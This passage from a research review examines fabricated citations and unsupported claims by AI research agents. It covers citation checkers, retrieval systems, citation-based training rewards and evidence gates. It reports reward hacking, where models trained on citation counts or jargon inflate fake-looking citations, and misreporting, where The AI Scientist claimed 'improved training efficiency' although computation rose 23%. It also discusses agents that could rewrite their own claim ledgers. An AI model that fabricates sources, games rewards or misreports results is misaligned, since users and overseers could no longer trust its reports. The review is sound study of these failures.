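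Sakai and colleagues report no accuracy figure for HalluCiteChecker. They confirmed that it finds invented references they had already identified in papers from a 2025 conference on language processing, but they did not measure how often it flags real ones. It could often flag real references outside computer science. For example, the default databases may well not include Anscombe's *Intention*, a philosophy book that is one of the sample references in their paper. The tool is fast, taking 7 to 35 seconds per paper on the three computers they tried, mostly to read the PDF.

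*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does report accuracy. Its checker uses a language model to read the references and make the final decision, and it searches in stages to save time. It first looks for a close match among references it has already verified. If there is none, it searches the web and compares the reference's title, authors, venue and identifier with the pages it finds. It consults scholarly sources, such as Google Scholar and publishers' pages, only if the earlier stages are inconclusive. A reference that still does not match counts as fake.

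"Fake" here includes references to real papers that get details seriously wrong. The team made 2,500 fake references for testing by altering genuine ones, for example by replacing a technical term in the title, adding a nonexistent author or changing the year. They mixed these with 3,586 genuine references. They also collected 467 faulty references and 2,889 correct ones from real manuscripts and labelled them by hand.

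CiteAudit correctly classified 96.6% of the first set and 94.9% of the second. These averages combine two kinds of result, which the next table shows separately. In each cell, the first figure is for the altered references and the second is for those from real manuscripts.

| Checker | Fake references caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CiteAudit | 97.1% / 95.1% | 3.8% / 5.2% |
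| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% / 78.4% | 0% / 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% / 75.2% | 14.2% / 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% / 74.7% | 93.8% / 26.2% |
| GPTZero (a commercial detector) | 72.4% / 72.4% | 17.4% / 47.0% |

GPT-5.2 rejected none of the genuine references in the first set but almost half of those in the second. Shi and colleagues found that general-purpose models did not reliably search even when told to, which may partly explain the difference. They also argue that their altered references behave like natural errors, but their statistical test covered only GPTZero's classifications of the fake references. Results for genuine references clearly differ between the two sets, so anyone choosing a checker should give more weight to the results from real manuscripts. Those results favour CiteAudit by a wide margin, though the same team built both the checker and the test.

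### Why most flags can be wrong

About 14% of the references from real manuscripts in that test were faulty. Most reference lists contain a much smaller share, so a flag on a typical list is more likely to be a false alarm than it was in the test.

Suppose an editor has 1,000 references, 20 of them invented. The checker catches 90% of the invented references and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones.

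| | Invented | Genuine | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 18 | about 20 | about 38 |
| Passed | 2 | about 960 | about 962 |
| All references | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 38 flags are right, even though the checker makes the correct decision about 98% of the time. A harness that deleted every flagged reference would remove 20 genuine references and 18 invented ones. With CiteAudit's error rates on real manuscripts, the same list would produce about 70 flags, of which 19 would be right. The proportion falls further in published work. If 4 references in 1,000 are invented, close to the estimate by Zhao and colleagues for arXiv, only about 15% of the example checker's flags are right.

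Checking the flagged references a second time helps a great deal if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A second checker with the same error rates would then confirm about 16 of the 18 correct flags and fewer than one of the 20 wrong ones. In practice the mistakes are related, because an old book or government report missing from one catalogue is often missing from the next. Xu and colleagues used people for the second check, and these reviewers dismissed about 70% of the flags the software had raised.

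A pass is much more informative than a flag in this example, because 960 of the 962 references that pass are genuine. But a pass shows only that the cited work exists.

### Retrieval and irrelevant sources

An agent that writes only from retrieved documents has less need to invent references. *BizSage* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for economics and business built on this principle. A language model split more than 130,000 papers into sections and linked the concepts in them, so the system can retrieve relevant sections instead of whole papers. Other agents then write, criticise and revise a draft.

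The researchers extracted every citation from 20 outputs of each of seven systems and looked them up in Crossref, a large registry of publications. People reviewed any reference that did not match. None of BizSage's 894 citations was invented, compared with 5 of 98 from InternAgent-1.5 and 2 of 75 from EvoScientist. The other four systems cited nothing, although two were not designed to write literature surveys.

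About 40% of InternAgent-1.5's valid citations, or some 37 papers, came from fields unrelated to the question, a problem Wu and colleagues call "domain drift". All of these papers would pass an existence check. Wu and colleagues report the problem for only this one rival, and they audited their own system themselves, so the comparison is best taken as evidence that domain drift occurs, not of how common it is.

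They also removed parts of BizSage to see what each contributed, and had GPT-4o score the resulting surveys from 1 to 5. Without section-level retrieval, the score for reliable citations fell from 4.14 to 3.19, while the score for coverage of the literature hardly changed (4.04 to 3.99). Removing the repeated rounds of revision lowered the citation score by about as much, to 3.15, so good retrieval alone was evidently not enough to make the citations reliable.

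### False claims returned by a tool

Retrieval can also bring back an agent's own mistakes. In the hospital example, the agent wrote "Harlow 2021: reminders cut missed appointments by 30%" in its notes. When it reopens the notes a day later, it receives that sentence as tool output, perhaps with a date and a record number, although nobody has checked it since.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether Claude Opus 5 is more likely to accept a false claim when it appears in a tool result than in plain text. In each conversation, the model was asked for the colour code of a made-up item and could choose one of three codes or abstain. Bronder planted a wrong code either in a record returned by a tool or in an earlier assistant message.

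In the first study, the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 conversations when that code came from the tool, and in none of 22 when it came from the assistant's earlier message. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. The difference is real, but its size is uncertain.

These two studies did not establish that the model trusts a claim because it comes from a tool, since the instructions had told it to retrieve the record. In a third study, the user announced two records in advance, one from a tool and one in ordinary text, and told the model to inspect both. The model accepted the wrong code in 57 of 60 conversations when the tool supplied it and in all 60 when the text did. Its acceptance seems to have depended on whether the task presented the claim as a record to use.

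Labelling the claim did not help. In one version of the first study, the tool's record had a field marking it "unchecked" and two notes of caution. The model still accepted the false code in 15 of 24 conversations, and it used a correct code in only 3 of 12, compared with 11 of 12 without the labels. The samples are small, but the results give little reason to think that attaching a warning to a note will stop an agent from relying on the note.

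In a separate run, the model could look up the answer with a reliable checking tool. It did so in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code. This was an unusually easy case because the tool was easy to use and always right. In the other studies, the model could not tell that the code was false, so repeating it was arguably just following instructions. Bronder tested only one model on one artificial task, not on real research notes.

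### Training that rewards the appearance of sources

The methods so far leave the model unchanged. Developers can also reward a model during training for how it cites, and the result depends heavily on what the reward measures.

Ordinary training may encourage invented references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested open-weight models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% after the first stage and 56.7% after the later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the later models than in the early ones, and had a larger effect than asking for a longer answer.

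One explanation is reward hacking, which means scoring higher on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. A grader who does not look up references will count an invented one as good support. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, and it scored the later models' output higher 86% of the time because they cited more. But no experiment in the study changed a training reward, and the later models may just be more likely to comply when asked for sources. Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not.

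Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer, without checking whether anything was correct. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%.

This collapse happened mostly because the model filled the space allowed for each answer, leaving no room for the final "yes" or "no" line. The share of responses with a usable answer dropped from 90% to 11%. Citation counting alone might have done less damage. More relevant here, every case name the researchers extracted from the trained model's output in one test passed a check for plausible volume, year and page numbers. The check did not use a legal database, so it could not establish whether the cases existed.

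A reward for tidy references has a similar weakness. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains models to write peer reviews and rebuttals, and its citation reward rose from −0.93 to 0.82 within 100 training steps. The model had learned to match its in-text citation numbers to the reference list and avoid duplicates, which it could do without reading the sources.

### Training that rewards support

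Other rewards depend on the content of the cited source, and a judge has to decide how strictly to compare the source with the sentence that cites it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) penalises factual sentences that need a citation and have none. Its measure of citation precision counts a snippet as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the sentence. Harlow's snippet would satisfy that rule because it does report the fall in missed appointments.

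In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long, cited reports. A language model graded each report against a list of criteria, and the training system added criteria as the reports changed. A separate reward encouraged citations that support the claims. This stage of training raised the model's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a test of scientific literature reviews that includes citation quality. Scores on three other tests rose by 6 to 15 points.

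The model could have gamed the citation reward by copying retrieved text word for word, since a copied sentence always matches its source. Shao and colleagues give this copying as an example of behaviour that a new criterion can penalise as soon as it appears. Their published scores do not separate the effects of the citation reward and the changing criteria. The final training run took 27,000 GPU hours, which is far more expensive than running a link checker.

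Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *Chaining the Evidence*. Their agents alternate between reasoning and tool calls, a design called ReAct that was introduced in 2022. They answer questions with several linked clues, such as which novelist was born in a port city, studied law and won a certain prize. Developers usually reward only the right final answer, so an agent that guesses correctly from the last clue gets the same reward as one that verifies all three.

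The new reward breaks the question into single facts and gives credit for a fact only if:

- the answer names every person, place or thing involved in it;
- the cited pages support it;
- a chain of supported facts connects it to the final answer.

A wrong final answer earns nothing. A correct one earns

reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (share of facts credited ÷ highest share among the agent's attempts at that question).

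If an attempt with a correct answer gets credit for four of ten facts and the best attempt gets credit for eight, the first attempt earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The researchers also count at most 20 cited pages per answer, so agents cannot collect credit by citing everything they find.

The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter model scored after different kinds of training. BrowseComp consists of web questions whose answers are hard to find, and GAIA tests general assistants. The citation weight is the 0.3 in the formula.

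| Training | BrowseComp | GAIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 46.0 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 14.7 | 41.1 |
| Citation reward added, weight 0.3 | 17.5 | 50.2 |
| Citation reward added, weight 0.5 | 17.0 | 42.4 |
| Weight 0.3, facts need not connect to the answer | 15.1 | 44.0 |
| Weight 0.3, wrong answers also earn citation credit | 13.3 | 40.8 |

At the right weight, the citation reward improved accuracy as well as support. At a weight of 0.5, most of the gain on GAIA disappeared, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward drew training away from the main task. When they dropped the requirement that facts connect to the answer, agents learned to find people or places that fitted single clues but were unrelated to the solution. Giving citation credit to wrong answers made the model perform worse than before this training.

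A 30-billion-parameter version also did better with the citation reward than without it. On a set of BrowseComp questions with about ten facts each, training for correct answers alone reduced the number of facts its citations supported from 6.2 to 5.3, while the citation reward raised it to 6.6. The gain over the untrained agent is small, and about a third of the facts were still unsupported by the pages the agent cited.

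## Experiments on gates between evidence and claims

Evidence gates hold back a claim until the required evidence is present. They can cover many kinds of evidence, including files in an agent's own working folder, which a citation lookup cannot find. The few experiments on these gates suggest that they can stop invented numbers, but the evidence that they reduce other unsupported claims is much weaker.

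### How a gate admits or blocks a claim

*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) describes files and scripts that surround a research agent and control which claims it may present as results. Every claim must pass along a fixed chain. The table follows one claim that Xia and Wang made about their own system through this chain.

| Link in the chain | What it is | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research question | The question that justifies the work | Does ResearchLoop reduce unsupported claims? |
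| Task contract | What the agent must do and produce, which files it may change and which claims it may not make | Run the same tasks with and without ResearchLoop |
| Evidence object | A saved file, such as a log or a table of results | A record of the runs, a fixed baseline and a file of audit labels |
| Gate | A list of the evidence this kind of claim needs | All three files must exist |
| Claim ledger | The stored list of claims and their status | "ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims": blocked |
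| Admitted claim | A claim the paper may state, within the scope the gate allows | None yet |

A person writes the gate in advance, and a script evaluates it. The script can check that a file exists, contains certain content, or has not changed since someone recorded its hash.

After each task, the system updates the stored state of the project:

S′ = S ⊕ Δ

S contains the research direction, the questions, the task contracts, the evidence, the ledger and a list of blockers, which are recorded obstacles such as a failed run. Δ contains the changes that one task may make. A task can add evidence, record blockers and change the status of claims, but it cannot rewrite the research direction. For each claim c linked to the task, the gate g examines the files A and the run report E:

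- If g(c, A, E) is satisfied, c becomes "admitted".
- If the evidence contradicts c, it becomes "contradicted", and the evidence stays on file.
- Otherwise c remains a draft or becomes "blocked", and the ledger records what is missing.

In the first versions of the project, Xia and Wang had no controlled runs, so the gate returned false and blocked the claim in the table. They then ran a pilot, which produced run records and audit labels. But its tasks were programming exercises that did not resemble research, so they closed that version as a negative result and the claim stayed blocked. They allowed the claim only after a later experiment, and only for the kind of audit that experiment used.

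A check for files could not have detected that the pilot used the wrong tasks. The gate that Xia and Wang print for this claim tests only whether the three files exist, so it would return true even if the labels showed no reduction. A gate tests only the condition someone wrote for it. In the hospital example, a gate that requires a saved copy of Harlow's article would admit the claim that reminders "cut" missed appointments, but one that requires a comparison with patients who received no reminders would block it.

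To protect against drift, the system locks the research direction in a file that agents may read but not change, and it rejects any task that is not linked to a research question. In the hospital manager's project, "patients over 65" would stay in that file however long the run lasted. The agent could still leave those words out of a search, and the lock would then help only if someone compared the results with the file. Xia and Wang report that only people changed the direction file in the first three versions, but they did not measure whether the work drifted.

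### Keeping the ledger outside the model's context

Xia and Wang give three reasons why a model shouldn't keep its own list of claims and evidence in its context. An agent that writes both the claims and the list can revise the list to fit the claims. The list may disappear when the session ends, or lose its blocked claims when the harness condenses the history. And a list kept in a conversation leaves no record of who changed a claim's status, when, and on what evidence.

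*From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) documents a small case of the second problem. A coordinating agent received a report stating that an idea was not novel enough to pursue and that nobody had measured whether the exact method worked. The coordinator first acknowledged this distinction but later left it out of a broader summary.

In *YouRA*, Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) built a research system that stores its hypotheses, gate results, failures and pointers to evidence in a file. In an ablation, they replaced the file with a short summary in the model's context. Four model judges scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10 on ten machine-learning tasks. The average score fell from 4.20 to 2.88 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 4.45 to 3.33 with Opus 4.5 and from 5.05 to 4.10 with Sonnet 4.6.

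These scores measure overall research quality. On hallucinations alone, the full YouRA system did no better than AI Scientist V2, an older system without such a file. Woo and colleagues estimate 317 for YouRA and 298 for AI Scientist V2, a difference that could be due to chance. A third system did worse, at 429. An external record therefore seems to help an agent do better research, but this comparison provides no evidence that it prevents false statements.

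Agents with access to a folder can usually edit the files in it, so moving the ledger into a file stops an agent from rewriting it only if the harness also withholds permission to change the file.

### The ResearchLoop experiment

Xia and Wang tested the protocol on 16 software-engineering research tasks, such as explaining a drop in performance or reconciling conflicting results. Each task supplied a folder of realistic logs, tables and settings, and the agent had to write a report. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, did every task three times, with different random seeds and sampling temperatures, under six conditions. A script then extracted the claims and labelled each as supported or unsupported.

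With the full protocol, about 5% of claims were unsupported, compared with about 13% with an unstructured prompt. The difference is 8.43 percentage points, a relative reduction of 63.3%.

| Condition | Unsupported claims, compared with the full protocol |
| --- | --- |
| Unstructured prompt | +8.43 points |
| Step-by-step prompt | +8.47 points |
| Protocol without the evidence gate | +5.41 points |
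| Protocol without the structured research questions | +3.39 points |
| Protocol without the audit step | +5.82 points |

The last three rows are ablations. Their increases add up to 14.6 points, more than the 8.43 points the whole protocol gained, so the parts' effects must overlap. The gate seemed to help more on complex tasks than on simple ones (6.43 points against 2.55), but with eight tasks in each group, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.67).

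Even the main result is uncertain. When Xia and Wang compared the rates task by task, the difference from the unstructured prompt had a p-value of 0.081, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their test treated the two conditions as separate samples, although both used the same 16 tasks, so a paired test might have given a clearer answer.

An earlier version of the experiment, with 225 runs, found that the evidence gate had no effect, although Xia and Wang describe it as having enough runs to detect one. They later corrected an error in the labelling script, which had counted introductory sentences as unsupported claims. The error had mainly inflated the rate for the condition without the gate, so correcting it should have made the gate look less useful and cannot explain why a benefit later appeared. Readers know of the earlier result because it remained in the ledger, which counts in the protocol's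 favour.

### What counted as supported

The labelling script counted a claim as supported if it referred directly to a file, table, metric or computation in the task folder. It did not check whether the claim matched the source. For example, "The new release is faster (see timings.csv)" would count as supported if the file existed, even if the timings showed that the release was slower. A correct claim without such a reference would count as unsupported.

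The protocol requires the agent to link its claims to files, and the script is more likely to label a claim as supported if it mentions a file. A lower rate could mean that the agent reasoned more carefully, or only that it mentioned its files more often. Xia and Wang also report better "trace completeness", but this is the share of claims that the script labelled as supported, so it adds no independent evidence. They acknowledge that human reviewers might label the claims differently.

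The full protocol also produced fewer claims than the two prompts did, which Xia and Wang describe as claim suppression acting as a quality filter. A percentage alone cannot show whether this was an improvement. The next table uses invented numbers, with rates close to those in the experiment.

| | Claims | Unsupported | Unsupported rate | Supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unstructured prompt | 100 | 13 | 13% | 87 |
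| Gated agent that makes fewer claims | 40 | 2 | 5% | 38 |
| Gated agent that makes as many claims | 100 | 5 | 5% | 95 |

Both gated agents have the same unsupported rate, though an agent can get a perfect score on this measure by saying almost nothing. The first avoids 11 unsupported claims, but its report also contains 49 fewer supported ones. That loss could be acceptable if the missing claims were trivial or repetitive, but not if they included the answer to the user's question.

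Checking an agent's claims does not always lead it to suppress them. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) reports an experiment on six datasets in which greatly increasing the weight of a verification score in the agent's objective did not significantly reduce the number of claims. The agents could make fewer claims, since an explicit instruction to do so cut the number by 18% to 35% on four of the datasets.

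A fair test needs to report how much the agent still says, along with its error rate. *FactReview* (2026), which presents a system for checking claims in scientific papers, reports both. The system covered 77.6% of the claims and wrongly passed 6.8% of the faulty ones, which is its false support rate. Codex covered about four points more (81.7%), but its false support rate was 15.3%.

A related weakness of measures that count unverifiable claims as failures is that saving more files improves the score even when the claims are no more accurate. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), between 3.6% and 16.7% of the claims made by a system called XCIENTIST did not verifiably match their sources, code or experiments. XCIENTIST did better than three other systems in every comparison, mostly because fewer of its claims were impossible to check.

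### The SciCode result

Xia and Wang's supplementary experiment avoids the labelling problem because its main outcome is whether code passes official tests. It used 50 steps from 15 problems in SciCode, a collection of scientific programming problems. An ordinary coding agent passed 7 steps, and the same agent with ResearchLoop passed 24. The share of unsupported claims in the agent's notes also fell, from 9.14% to 2.56%.

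This is a large improvement in the code, but with only one run per condition and no ablation, it is unclear whether the gate contributed. The agent may just have worked through the problems more carefully. In an earlier test on 30 problems from a mathematics competition, a five-phase reasoning procedure that Xia and Wang also call ResearchLoop raised the number of correct answers from 1 to 20. Those problems have no experimental files for a gate to check, so a structured procedure can evidently produce large gains without one.

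### A gate that examines the evidence

A gate can test a finding instead of looking for a file. Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Triage-PiEvo*, studied agents that search for better molecules and materials and keep a list of scientific principles to guide the search. When a result surprises the agent, the cause may be a real mechanism it did not know about or a faulty measurement. Adopting a false principle misdirects all the later work, while missing a true one only delays the discovery. The agent should therefore revise its principles only if

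probability that the mechanism is real > cost of a false revision ÷ (cost of a false revision + cost of a missed mechanism).

If a false revision is nine times as bad as a miss, the probability that the revision is correct has to exceed 0.9. In practice, the gate approximates this with three checks. Once the measurement has been repeated, the agent may use the result in its search. If an independent evaluator agrees, the agent may propose a new principle. It may accept the principle only after the effect also appears in cases it has not seen before.

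With all three checks, 4.8% of revisions were false. The figure rose to 34.5% without the check on unseen cases, and to 45.8% when a repeat from the same source counted as independent evidence. The full gate still admitted 92.4% of the true mechanisms, so its low error rate did not come from rejecting everything. Li and colleagues tested decisions about an agent's working principles, not sentences in a paper, but their design measures both errors a gate can make, admitting what is false and rejecting what is true. The 45.8% result also suggests a risk in self-review, since an agent that rereads its own result consults the same source twice.

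### A registry of measured numbers

AutoResearchClaw has a gate for numbers. While the experiments run, the system stores every measured value and its experimental condition in a registry, which the writing agent can read but not change. Software fills in the paper's tables from the registry, then extracts every number from the finished draft and looks for a match under the same condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the system rejects the draft. In other sections, it replaces the unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

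Matching by condition matters because a search for the number alone would have accepted nearly all the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced.

*AutoResearchClaw* tested this gate on ten machine-learning topics without human guidance, running the system three times per topic and keeping the best paper. Papers counted as accepted if they scored at least 5 out of 10. With the gate, 3 of the 10 papers were accepted. Without it, 5 were accepted, but 3 of those contained values that appeared in no measurement record. The number of accepted papers with only recorded values was therefore three with the gate and two without it.

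This is better evidence for a gate than the ResearchLoop percentages because the team inspected the papers by hand, but it covers only ten topics. The gate hardly changed average quality (5.62 with it, 5.48 without), so its benefit was to keep out invented numbers.

In a separate set of 70 runs, with and without guidance, 13 produced no valid paper. The checkpoint that blocks drafting without a usable measurement stopped 11 of these. The causes varied:

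- the experiments had produced no real results;
- necessary software was missing;
- a dataset would not load;
- the design was invalid or too ambitious for the time available.

Stopping was right in all these cases, but a missing software package needs a different fix from a flawed experiment. The team calls the block correct as a safety check and proposes that the system also report the cause.

Genuine measurements can pass the gate and still be useless. In one run, AutoResearchClaw compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. All eight came out with exactly zero bias and zero variance, so the experiment had failed to distinguish them. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued, as in many of the logs that Fei and colleagues studied. The gate passed the zeros because they were genuine measurements, and the system wrote a complete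 paper even though the results could not answer the research question.

### Automatic and guided runs

The same 70 runs compared seven levels of human involvement on ten topics. The guidance was scripted to imitate what an expert would say at certain stages, and no people took part live. The table gives acceptances out of all ten topics, so a run without a valid paper counts against its level.

| Mode | When guidance arrives | Valid papers | Average quality of valid papers | Accepted |
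| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-Auto | Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | Six important decisions | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses and design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft and final check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

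CoPilot did best, and guidance limited to either half of the project achieved much less. Early advice can make an impossible experiment feasible, but it does not stop the paper from overstating the result. Advice that comes late can correct the claims but cannot supply missing evidence. On the topic with the eight identical results, the CoPilot script included an instruction to check that the methods produced different outcomes. This time they did, and the score rose from 4 to 8.

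The team concludes that a few well-placed interventions work better than constant supervision. But the comparison with Step-by-Step is hard to interpret, because that mode covers all six of CoPilot's stages and, according to the paper, received the same guidance there. Most of its other interventions were simple approvals, which the team says added noise. Approvals seem unlikely to have lowered quality by two points, and with a single run per topic, chance may have played a large part.

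The scripts may also be more helpful than a real supervisor, because someone who knows in advance that an experiment might produce identical results can write the right advice, while a busy researcher may not notice the problem. In the run with the identical results, the reported score came from the system's own final quality check, one of the stages where CoPilot receives guidance.

### The case for claim-level auditability

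Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that reports are now so quick to write that checking them has become the bottleneck. They want every important claim to link to its evidence in a form readers can search. *ScientistOne* (2026) proposes the same standard for all research papers, whether people or machines wrote them.

Their main example concerns The AI Scientist, an early automated research system. Its task was to reduce the computing cost of training a neural network without losing accuracy. Accuracy improved, but computation rose by 23%. The system nevertheless reported "improved training efficiency" in its paper. The logs recorded what the system had run but not why it treated higher accuracy as efficiency, so the evaluators spent hours reconstructing the error from the code.

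Rasheed and colleagues propose storing a graph that connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each connection has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts". Four measures then describe how easy the report is to audit:

- **Coverage:** the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- **Soundness:** the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
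- **Contradiction transparency:** the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions.
- **Audit effort:** the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

The third measure addresses a weakness of search, which finds pages on the same topic as a claim whether they support or refute it. An agent that blends a study supporting a treatment with one refuting it may write a cautious summary that hides the disagreement.

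They also answer four objections. The first is that better models will solve the problem, and they reply that readers need to know where a claim comes from even when it is true. The second is that ordinary logs are sufficient, and they reply that logs record actions without the reasons for a conclusion. The other two are that maintaining the graph takes too many resources and that constant checking causes delays. They reply that finding errors later would take more resources and time. The first two replies are persuasive without measurements, but the last two need them, and the paper contains no experiment that provides them.

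Their definition of an auditable agent requires checking to take much less effort than producing the research. Hardly any human check could meet a literal reading of that standard, because an agent can produce a report in minutes. It makes more sense to compare the effort of checking with the effort of doing the research by hand. The measures also do not discourage claim suppression. A report with a single well-sourced claim would score perfectly on coverage and soundness, so they need a further measure of how much of the question the report answers.

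### When gates become paperwork

Xia and Wang warn that gates can turn into paperwork if they "reward documentation volume over critical reasoning". Their own project illustrates the risk. The final package passed all 159 automatic checks, including checks of checksums, page format and whether the PDF's metadata revealed the authors' names. Such checks are useful before a submission, but none of them tests whether a claim that mentions a file matches the file's contents.

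*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes recording which field the agent read, which value it took and what comparison it made. A reviewer could then list every claim whose number differs from the cited value. The paper describes such a record as an aid to review, not a guarantee of truth.

Someone still has to decide whether a gate tests the right thing. In a case from *From Experiments to Decisions*, an agent made predictions for drilled wells and could adjust its model separately for each one. A gate accepted an adjustment if it improved the predictions on an earlier section of the well. The gate worked as written. Raising the required improvement from 0% to 5% cut accepted adjustments from 96 to 25, but the error on the section that mattered barely changed (6.556 against 6.572). *From Experiments to Decisions* concludes that whether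 a gate applies is a scientific judgement, which writing the rule down in advance does not settle.

Gates also take time to write and maintain. Xia and Wang say a task contract took them less than five minutes and exploratory work can use a lighter gate. They concede a checklist or a standard submission template might be enough for some projects. Their experiment did not test this, because it compared the full protocol only with two prompts and with versions of itself.

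## How research skills are written and what inspections of the files find

A team that does not want to build an evidence gate can still give its agent a checklist, usually packaged as a skill. Skills are quick to write and share, and researchers have inspected well over 100,000 of them. An inspection can find missing triggers, files and checks, but not whether an agent follows the skill's instructions or works better because of them.

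### The skill format

Anthropic created the format to give Claude new abilities, such as filling in PDF forms, and made it an open standard in December 2025. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the standard "deliciously tiny" but "quite heavily under-specified".

According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file. The file starts with a header, which must give the skill's name (up to 64 characters) and a description (up to 1,024 characters). Instructions for the agent follow in ordinary text, with no restrictions imposed by the format. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and other files such as templates.

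An agent loads a skill in stages, so that its context window does not fill up with instructions it does not need:

1. When a session starts, the harness adds the name and description of every installed skill to the prompt. This takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word).
2. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole of SKILL.md, which should be shorter than 5,000 tokens.
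3. The agent opens reference files and runs scripts only when it needs them.

At first the agent sees only a skill's description, so it may overlook a good skill if the description is vague. Agent Skills gives "Helps with PDFs" as a poor example and recommends stating both what the skill does and when to use it. This is only a recommendation, and the official validator checks nothing below the header, so a skill with wrong instructions can pass.

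Search results give an agent information, tools let it act, and a skill gives it a procedure. In the hospital example, a search returns the sentence about the fall in missed appointments, and a lookup tool returns the catalogue record for Harlow 2021. A skill would explain when to look up a reference, how to compare the source with the sentence that cites it, and what to do if they disagree. As Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scientific Agent Skills*, a skill has no runtime of its own. Any script in its folder runs only when the model or the harness starts it.

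### Collections of research skills

Kassis and colleagues describe a free library of 163 skills that the company K-Dense maintains. It covers 16 areas, including genomics, medical imaging and scientific writing. Many of its rules target mistakes that make an analysis invalid even though the code runs. For example, an agent that measures 100 cells from each of three mice may treat them as 300 independent samples. The skill on experimental design says to count the three mice as the samples instead. A skill on laboratory methods requires the agent to set its acceptance criteria before it collects data. Another skill, for searching databases, requires it to compare the number of records retrieved with the number expected, and to note where and when it got them.

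Loading in stages makes a library of this size practical. All 163 descriptions take 14,246 tokens, or 7.1% of a 200,000-token context window, while the full documentation would fill almost 15 such windows. But the agent must choose a skill from descriptions with a median length of only 67 tokens, and some are worded very similarly, such as those for the chemistry toolkits datamol and rdkit. Kassis and colleagues added pointers between most of the closest pairs, but they did not measure how often an agent chooses correctly.

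A warning can also be in a file that the agent doesn't read. The library's README, an introduction for human readers, describes the imaging and pathology skills as research-only, but an agent that loads one of them reads SKILL.md and not the README. Kassis and colleagues confirmed an explicit limit on use in only 10 of the 163 instruction files, though their keyword search may have missed some. Five of those 10 files belong to the nine clinical and regulatory skills.

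Automatic checks cover the headers of all 163 skills. For the 105 skills with scripts, they also test, among other things, whether the code parses and whether the file paths in the instructions exist. When Kassis and colleagues ran the path check on the other 58, they found broken paths in two. The automatic checks don't test whether a procedure is scientifically right, which depends on human review. Kassis and colleagues report no test of whether the library improves an agent's work.

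Research Agora, the proposed marketplace, has skills that a researcher starts by typing a command. *The Evolution Stack* lists /paper-references, which checks that every entry in a bibliography file matches a real paper, and /paper-review, which produces structured feedback on a paper. Other skills compare a paper with its code or check its statistical claims. Typing the command avoids the risk that the model fails to use the skill, but the researcher has to remember to type it.

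The guide recommends that researchers delegate citation verification to agents but decide for themselves which papers are relevant and what the results mean. Checking whether a source supports a claim belongs partly to both groups of tasks, because it involves deciding what the source's results mean.

In *NORA*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent that has 21 skills and works with geographic data. They propose that every skill have an input-output contract specifying what it needs and what it must produce. Each use of a skill should also leave a provenance record of the data sources, settings, intermediate results and decisions. For instance, NORA's skill for downloading data records every dataset in a file named DATA_MANIFEST.md.

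In a study of crime in Atlanta, this file recorded each dataset's retrieval date, variables and licence. When NORA could not access the police department's data, the skill's validation step flagged that it was missing, and the researcher supplied the data file. Without that step, an agent might have used synthetic data instead.

A provenance record can correctly name a data source without showing whether the data are adequate. In a study of flood risk in a New Jersey town, NORA took its list of buildings from OpenStreetMap and did not detect that the list was substantially incomplete. The download skill lists coverage as a criterion for judging a source, but the researchers still had to find the gap themselves.

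Zhou and colleagues summarise their design as "skills encode intent and the harness encodes guarantees". For example, before every tool call, NORA's harness runs a script that logs the call and blocks destructive commands. As de Macedo argues, the same rules would be a weaker control if they were written into a skill.

### A skill that audits citations

skills.sh's *Citation Claim Audit* is a short public skill for checking a draft before release. The agent splits the text into single claims, classifies each one (as causal or comparative, for example), finds the cited evidence and gives a verdict. It then records the claims that fail and proposes the smallest edit that keeps the supported meaning.

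The invented skill below follows the same steps and adds scripts, limits of use and a rule for sources the agent cannot open. The last column shows how much of each line a program could enforce.

| Part | Text of the skill | Can a program enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
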